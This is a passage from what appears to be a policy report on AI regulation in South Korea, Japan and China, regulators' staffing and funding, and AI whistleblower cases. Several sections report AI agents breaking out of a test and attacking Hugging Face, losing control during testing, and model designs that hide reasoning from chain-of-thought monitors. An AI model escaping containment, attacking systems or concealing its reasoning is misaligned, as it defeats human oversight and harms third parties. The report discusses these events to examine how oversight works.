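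The threshold for that last group is 10^26 computing operations, the same as in California. The act's enforcement decree adds further conditions. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met them all, so the act's strictest safety duties applied to no one at that point. Developers have trained larger models since.

Under Article 40, the ministry can demand documents or send officials to a company's premises to examine its records if it suspects that the company has broken its labelling, safety or high-impact duties, or receives a complaint about a breach. If the officials find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it, which could mean suspending a service if there is no other way to end the breach. The ministry cannot use such an order against a dangerous model that fully complies with the act, although EU regulators can act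 against such systems.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in about 13 seconds. The fine applies only to failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. (Foreign companies need a representative if they pass certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea.) Suppose the evaluator worked in Seoul, and her employer left the dangerous result out of the assessment it sent to the ministry. The ministry would have to discover the omission and order a correction, and could fine the company only if it refused.

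The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest could come in late January 2027. Until then, it is supposed to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The grace period is sensible for startups, which had complained that they weren't ready, but it is harder to justify for the world's largest developers, which already had to meet similar duties in Europe.

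Other South Korean laws have had more effect on AI companies so far. In February 2025 the country's data protection commission raised concerns about how the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled users' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea for about ten weeks while it made changes.

### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI. It set up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet, led by the Prime Minister and including every other minister, to write a national plan and guidelines. Article 7 requires businesses using AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act contains no penalty for those that don't.

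Article 16 is the closest the act comes to a power of investigation. It requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice and information. If a company ignores the advice, the government can publish its findings. Officials have said this could include naming the company in serious cases. The act doesn't allow officials to search a company's offices, fine it or shut down its service.

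Japan's government has made such requests to large foreign companies. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to let its video generator, Sora 2, infringe copyright in Japanese manga and anime. In January 2026 it asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people, and the minister responsible said she would consider legal measures if nothing improved. X restricted the feature that month. Regulators in several other countries, some with the power to fine X, were also pursuing the company, so it is hard to know how much Japan's request contributed.

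Publicity can be effective against a company that wants Japanese customers and has done something the public can easily understand, but it is a poor way to obtain secret information. If the evaluator worked in Tokyo and told officials about the missing test result, they could ask her employer for it. If the company refused, they could announce the refusal, but they would still not have the result.

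Japanese officials can still use other laws. For example, the data protection commission can order a company to stop mishandling personal data, and a company that disobeys faces a criminal fine of up to ¥100 million (roughly $650,000). As in the UK, this helps only if an older law covers the danger.

### China: approval before launch

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, public security, science and education. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. A company can't lawfully launch such a service until the regulator accepts the filing.

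A startup in Shanghai that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot would go through these steps:

1. **Apply.** The startup contacts the CAC's Shanghai office. If it had built the chatbot on another company's approved model, it could usually use a shorter procedure called registration.
2. **Test the training data.** Under a technical document from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced while keeping the same approach, staff check at least 4,000 random items by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable.
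3. **Test the answers.** The startup writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and tries a sample of at least 1,000 on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.
4. **Submit the results.** The Shanghai office receives the assessment with the test questions, the list of blocked keywords and the terms of service. It reviews them and tests the model itself.
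5. **Wait for Beijing.** The Shanghai office passes the application to the national CAC, which makes its own review. If the CAC approves, it adds the chatbot to a public list and gives it a number, which the startup must display.
6. **File the algorithm.** Within ten working days of launch, the startup also files details of how its algorithm works. The CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing or explain why it won't.

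By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services. It publishes approvals but not rejections, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate.

If a chatbot fails, the startup must fix the problems, for example by filtering its training data again, and pass another test before launching. If it launches anyway, officials can order it to suspend the service. In 2024, local officials in Chongqing ordered one company to stop offering access to ChatGPT because it had not completed an assessment, and made another suspend its AI writing tool for 15 days because the tool had produced banned content. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

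Under Article 19 of the measures, officials can still inspect a service after approving it, and can require its provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. The measures set no fines of their own but refer to other laws. The harshest of these, on personal data, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

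China's system shows that a state can require approval for hundreds of AI services without stopping its companies from competing. It is a less useful guide to preventing catastrophes, because its tests mostly cover what a chatbot says. The first group of the 31 risks covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The 2024 document mentions self-replication and help with biological weapons as longer-term concerns but sets no test for either. The measures also exempt any model that a company doesn't offer to the public, however dangerous it is, so they would not apply if the evaluator worked in Beijing and the missing result came from an internal model.

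### The four systems compared

| | UK | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead body** | None; at least 13 regulators, with the AI Security Institute testing models | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Strategic Headquarters | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| **Power to obtain information** | Regulators can demand it in their own fields; the institute can only ask | Can demand documents and inspect premises if it suspects a breach | Can ask, but the AI act has no penalty for refusing | Test results before launch; inspections afterwards |
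| **Power to stop a service** | Only under other laws, such as data protection | Can order a company to stop a breach of the act | None under the AI act | Can refuse a launch, suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked |
| **Maximum penalty** | None specific to AI; up to 10% of worldwide turnover under consumer law | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None under the AI act | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, under data protection law |
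| **Known enforcement** | Meta changed its terms for Muse; £50,000 fine for a "nudify" site | No fines due before late January 2027 | Public requests to OpenAI and X | Suspensions in Chongqing; action against more than 3,500 products in 2025 |

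## Do AI regulators have enough money and staff?

A regulator can use its powers only if it has staff who understand frontier models and the money to test them. Most of the bodies described so far are small. CAISI, the US testing centre, has a yearly appropriation of $10 million, and the EU AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 staff. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, each employ thousands of people.

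### The figures

Some of these figures cover much more than AI. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Body | Date | Staff | Budget | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Staff: June 2026; budget: 2025 | Over 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | €46.5 million | Regulation and promotion of AI |
| Germany's Bundesnetzagentur | 2025 | About 3,000 | – | Mostly telecoms, energy, post and railways |
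| Dutch data protection authority | 2026 | – | €3.6 million a year | Planned funding for supervising algorithms |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | Over three times CAISI's | About $80–90 million a year | AI testing and research |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | – | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | AI testing and standards |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Law starts January 2027 | – | – | Frontier developers |
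| NRC | Fiscal 2025 | About 2,800 | $944 million | All civilian nuclear regulation |
| SEC | Fiscal 2025 | About 4,200 | $2.1 billion | All securities regulation |

The AI Office's headcount comes from a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figure overstates how many people supervise companies, because several of the office's six units mainly promote AI, for instance in robotics and health care, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. In November 2025 the office planned to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The €46.5 million figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and seems to be start-up funding, so it may not be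 a yearly budget.

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for the following year. It also lists 93 existing AI posts, but these cover all of NIST's AI work.

The British figure is an estimate. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts the loan and says the UK institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI. New York's office has even less of a track record, and the law firm Davis Polk described it as "as-yet-unnamed".

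### Staff per company, and budget against revenue

In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries, so it supervises at least that many. Its safety unit therefore has roughly 1.3 people per company at most:

40 staff ÷ 30 companies ≈ 1.3

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 employees for each of the country's roughly 94 operating reactors, although some of those employees regulate hospitals and other users of radioactive material. The Securities and Exchange Commission has only about one employee for every ten of the roughly 40,000 firms and other entities it oversees.

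The SEC's ratio shows why headcount can mislead. Most of those 40,000 entities do familiar things under old rules, and outside auditors check many of their accounts. The AI Office's hardest work concerns a few developers of the most capable models. If all 40 safety staff were split evenly among ten such developers, four people would oversee each one. That is a reasonable number for reading documents but a small one for testing a model that changes every few months.

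The second ratio compares a regulator's budget with the revenue of one large developer, assumed here to be $50 billion a year. CAISI's appropriation is 0.02% of that revenue. The UK institute's budget is about 0.17%, the NRC's 1.9% and the SEC's 4.3%. The ratio is a fair guide to how easily a developer could outspend its regulator on lawyers and experts, but a poor one to how much supervision the developer needs, because revenue can double without the model becoming any more dangerous.

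Both ratios also count all staff equally. One person who knows how to uncover a model's hidden abilities may be more useful than twenty who can only check whether a form is complete. Transformer reports that CAISI, despite its size, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

### Why hiring is difficult

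Most of the 34 new posts in NIST's budget request are for scientists and engineers paid either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that CAISI's technical staff need at least the top grade of the normal federal pay scale, which reaches about $195,000 in Washington. AI companies pay far more. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to press reports late that year.

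The government can't close that pay gap with a modest budget increase. NIST expects the new posts to provide 25 full-time workers in the first year. Paying each of them $500,000 would cost $12.5 million, more than CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation, and they would still earn well below OpenAI's average.

Public bodies therefore have to attract staff in other ways. The AI Security Institute advertises a pension contribution of 28.97% of salary, which is £28,970 a year for someone earning £100,000. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher might accept lower pay for two years to work on national security, but an agency that relies on such people has to keep replacing them. It may also lose staff to another government. Transformer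 found that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

US agencies have some special hiring powers. NIST can use separate pay scales to pay senior scientists above the normal ceiling, and it can borrow staff from other agencies. Universities and nonprofits can also lend employees to the government. The Institute for Progress treats both kinds of loan as stopgaps, which seems right because borrowed experts usually leave just as they have learned the job.

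#### Conflicts of interest

Regulators can most easily find people who understand frontier models at frontier developers, but hiring them can create conflicts of interest. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their finances. A researcher who joins CAISI with OpenAI shares would normally have to sell them or stay out of cases involving OpenAI, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Even without shares, someone who hopes to return to the company has a reason to treat it leniently. A ban on returning for a year or two would reduce this problem but discourage some people from joining.

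Governments can also be too suspicious of industry experience. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. If past work for an unpopular company disqualifies a candidate, CAISI will have trouble finding a director who has built the systems it tests.

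### Computing power and access to models

A regulator also needs computing power, because testing a model properly can mean running it thousands of times. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

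Suppose a model can break into a well-defended network, but each attempt has only a 2% chance of success and costs $500 in computing time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The tester has an 18% chance of seeing the model succeed in ten attempts, which cost $5,000, and a 98% chance in 200 attempts, which cost $100,000. A regulator that can afford only ten attempts could therefore run the same test as a richer one and wrongly conclude that the model was safe, even though a criminal with stolen computing time might make more than ten attempts.

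The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The estimate includes only about $6 million for computing power, which may be too little if the UK institute is right about the cost of good tests.

Testers need access to developers' models as well as computers. CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The UK institute says it has "priority access to top models". Neither body can require developers to give it access, as the AI Office can.

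### Who should pay?

#### Yearly appropriations

CAISI, like most government bodies, relies on money that the legislature approves each year. This gives elected politicians control, but it also lets them weaken a regulator without repealing any of its powers, and it can make planning difficult. CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years while its workload has grown.

In 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, the most that House rules then allowed. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

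#### Fees on the companies regulated

A 2019 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover roughly all of its annual budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees on the companies it licenses. The NRC charges about $300 an hour for work on a particular company's application or inspection, so a 1,000-hour review costs the applicant about $300,000. It also charges an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor to cover work that benefits the industry as a whole.

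Charging licensees fees spares taxpayers most of the cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC still depends on Congress, which decides how much it can spend each year. The fees then repay the Treasury. A 2019 law also capped the annual reactor fee. Licensees who pay for every hour of a review have a strong reason to lobby for shorter reviews.

Fees would be riskier for an AI regulator because it would have few companies to charge. If five developers paid equal fees, losing one would cut the regulator's income by a fifth. Hourly fees might also discourage small developers from asking for advice, although charging them a lower rate would help.

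#### A levy

A levy spreads a regulator's costs across an industry without charging for particular pieces of work. The SEC collects a tiny fee on sales of securities and adjusts the rate so the total roughly matches its appropriation. No single firm contributes enough to threaten the agency by withholding business. But Congress still sets the SEC's budget, as it does the NRC's.

Under its Digital Services Act, the EU already charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. An AI developer that made no profit would pay nothing under that formula, however capable its models. That would be a serious flaw in an industry where companies often spend more than they earn. A levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this. A 0.1% levy on revenue would charge a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue $50 million a year,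 five times CAISI's appropriation.

A levy makes a regulator more independent only if the regulator can keep the money without a yearly vote by legislators, as the main US regulator of national banks does. This weakens democratic control, so such a regulator needs published accounts and outside audits. New York may be well placed to try something similar because its Department of Financial Services already covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

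Donations are a worse way to fund core work. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's activities, including CAISI's. The Institute for Progress suggests using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships. That could help with recruitment, but a company whose models CAISI tests shouldn't be able to choose which tests it pays for.

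### Have shortages weakened supervision?

The clearest sign of trouble is that the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI, partly because governments were late to set up national authorities. Technical standards were late too, so staff shortages can't fully explain the postponement.

In the United States and the UK the evidence is more indirect. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This fits the difference in their budgets, but CAISI may have found problems that nobody disclosed, and the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. NIST's budget request said the extra money would raise the number of published test reports from four to eight a year. The halt on publishing makes that look optimistic, even with the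 extra money.

More money would not necessarily give CAISI more influence, either. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which followed a struggle between presidential advisers. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money, and both could happen.

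### Should capacity wait for proven need?

Some lawmakers would rather expand CAISI gradually. Representative Jay Obernolte believes it will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to authorise that sum because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what it would need. There are good reasons for caution. An agency that hires quickly may fill its posts with people who don't understand frontier models, and will find it hard to dismiss them later. Some of the work may also shrink, as the Institute for Progress expects much of the early effort to go into building tests that CAISI can reuse for years.

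Private evaluators might also make some government testing unnecessary. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press' report what role government testers have if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own. One answer is that government testers could at least check some of the private evaluators' results, since a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator.

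A regulator without testers is unlikely to find the proof it is waiting for. Building a team after an emergency has started is also slow. In its own plan, NIST assumes that delays in filling 34 posts will leave it short the equivalent of nine full-time workers in the first year. New hires also have to learn the job.

A sensible compromise would be to pay for a permanent group of expert testers now and keep a reserve for emergencies. The Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses could serve as the reserve. CAISI could also sell testing to other agencies, which would give Congress some evidence of demand before it paid for a much larger center.

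## What has happened to AI workers who raised concerns?

An AI regulator with few testers of its own depends heavily on employees willing to talk. Since 2024, a number of AI workers have raised concerns in public, and some have lost their jobs. Most of the well-known cases involve OpenAI, which disputes several of the workers' accounts.

### Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2024

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found in his spare time that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, made violent and sexual images in response to harmless-looking prompts. He reported this inside the company for about three months, then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March 2024. Microsoft said it had proper channels for such concerns, and within days it blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Jones did not work on Copilot Designer, so his position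 was much like that of the engineer in the first section's example, who finds a dangerous test result in a shared folder.

A month later OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. What they had allegedly leaked was unclear at the time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also believed he had angered the company by sending its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

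### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Staff who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was around 85% of his family's net worth.

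Vox reported the terms in May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The company probably never carried out the threat, but the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet.

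Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to criticise the company.

Dropping these clauses removed only part of the financial pressure. AI companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose a company grants an evaluator $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, then dismisses her after one year. Under an ordinary share agreement, she keeps $1 million and loses $3 million.

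### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI workers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
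2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious, because it asks a company to tolerate a breach of confidentiality if the employee believes the proper channels didn't work. An employee might believe this simply because the board considered her warning and disagreed. The signatories tried to limit this problem by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but they did not say who would decide whether it was adequate.

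OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. It had promised the hotline in March 2024, after a law firm's review of the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial rewards the government pays some whistleblowers. An SEC rule prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the agency, and the whistleblowers asked it to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

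The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually investigates in private, so its silence does not show whether it rejected the complaint, dropped it or is still looking into it. The complaint had some influence in Congress. The whistleblowers also sent it to Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year.

### A dismissal, a warning and a resignation in 2026

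In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who ran its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

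Later that year, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

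It is hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events. This gives some support to the two employees' argument, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack after studying how it happened. A law against retaliation would not have helped the employees, who reported no retaliation and needed someone outside the company with the power to delay the tests.

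Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September, warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Journal's article as published in Hindustan Times, reports that Altman and Dario Amodei both endorsed slowing AI research after he left. Most whistleblower laws would have offered Coxon little protection because he wasn't exposing a hidden breach of the rules.

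### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. All three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

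A leak started the investigation that led to their dismissal. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Its security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

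METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, so he was not simply an outsider. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and says he talked to Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's internal chat system. Some of their contact was therefore part of Korbak's job, and the disagreement is about which contact went beyond it.

The three gave their side in posts, interviews and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to OpenAI's oversight committees. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes several of the posts.

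| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| **Balesni** | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing it | As for Korbak |
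| **Wang** | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company or being The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters. Korbak thinks OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni wrote that it dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to the Associated Press.

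OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct".

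OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers say they never got a written explanation, so they can deny only the accusations they have heard. Neither side has published the Signal messages, and some of them may no longer exist. The blogger Zvi sympathises with the researchers, but in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* he accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

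#### Inquiries since the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Altman with eleven sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. By early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had answered or that the three had filed a legal complaint. A company doesn't have to answer a letter from members of Congress, though it would have to respond to a committee subpoena.

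California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, which he calls a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations yet. If they are true, employees who watched the tests could tell the state a good deal that it has not learned from its subpoenas.

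#### Talking to outside evaluators

Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators, but it has not done so. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. However, the evaluators have less freedom than Altman suggested in September, when he promised employee-like access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, using its computers, and may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

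In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

Apollo cannot publish information based on what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If the evaluator in the example told Apollo that a dangerous test result was missing from her employer's safety report, and the company wouldn't confirm it, Apollo would have to find the result itself before publishing it. Apollo could still say that the company had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from unfounded accusations,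 and perhaps also protects the employee, since a published remark could identify her. But it gives the company considerable control over what the public learns from its staff.

Anthropic has simpler rules on what its staff may say. In October it told them to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models, so employees can check the list before they speak. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and they asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

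### What companies offer inside

OpenAI has an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive could go to a board member. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel.

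A reporting channel that covers only breaches of company policy misses dangers the policy doesn't mention. Suppose a company promises to test its models for help with biological weapons, and an engineer finds that one of them can sabotage water systems. No one has broken the policy, so the engineer needs a channel that also accepts reports of risk.

Outsiders struggle to assess these arrangements because companies have published so little about them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. Outsiders can use a published policy to check whether contractors are covered and who investigates a complaint about an executive. But they also need to know how many reports a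 company receives and what it does about them, and they can't learn that from a policy document.

Staff can also go to the board informally. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on monitoring with a board member and a senior executive before his dismissal. Even if they supported it, he may not have had permission to discuss it with anyone else. An employee in his position would be safer with written permission that names the people they may talk to.

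In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for a slower pace of AI development. Wang put the total number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of frontier developers, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The petition gives a rough idea of how many AI workers will speak publicly as a group. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting your own manager, so the count is weak evidence of whether workers trust their company's reporting channels. Measuring that would require asking a random sample of staff, including those who have never complained, in an anonymous survey whether they know where to report a danger and whether they expect to suffer for it.

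### The problem of motive

The timing of a dismissal is often the only public evidence of why it happened, but it can be misleading. If a researcher raises a concern every month, a dismissal for any reason will come within a month of one. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all been outspoken for months. Wang was also one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition, and there are no reports that the company dismissed signatories in large numbers. That is evidence against a general policy of firing critics, but it is weak evidence about why the company dismissed these three, whose work involved unusually sensitive information and, in two cases, close contact with outside evaluators.

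A comparison with similar employees would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI had only warned ten other employees who used Signal to discuss work with outsiders. That would suggest that something besides Signal explained the dismissals, though it might be a more serious breach rather than the researchers' advocacy. If the company had dismissed all ten, including some who had never criticised it, its explanation would look much stronger. The company holds nearly all the records needed for this comparison, so a worker can usually get them only through a lawsuit or an official investigation.

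Even perfect evidence might show more than one motive. An employer may discover a breach of confidentiality and punish it more harshly because it considers the employee a nuisance. That employee could still meet her burden under the contributing-factor test. People arguing publicly about the October dismissals have mostly assumed that there was a single reason.

### Cases that never become public

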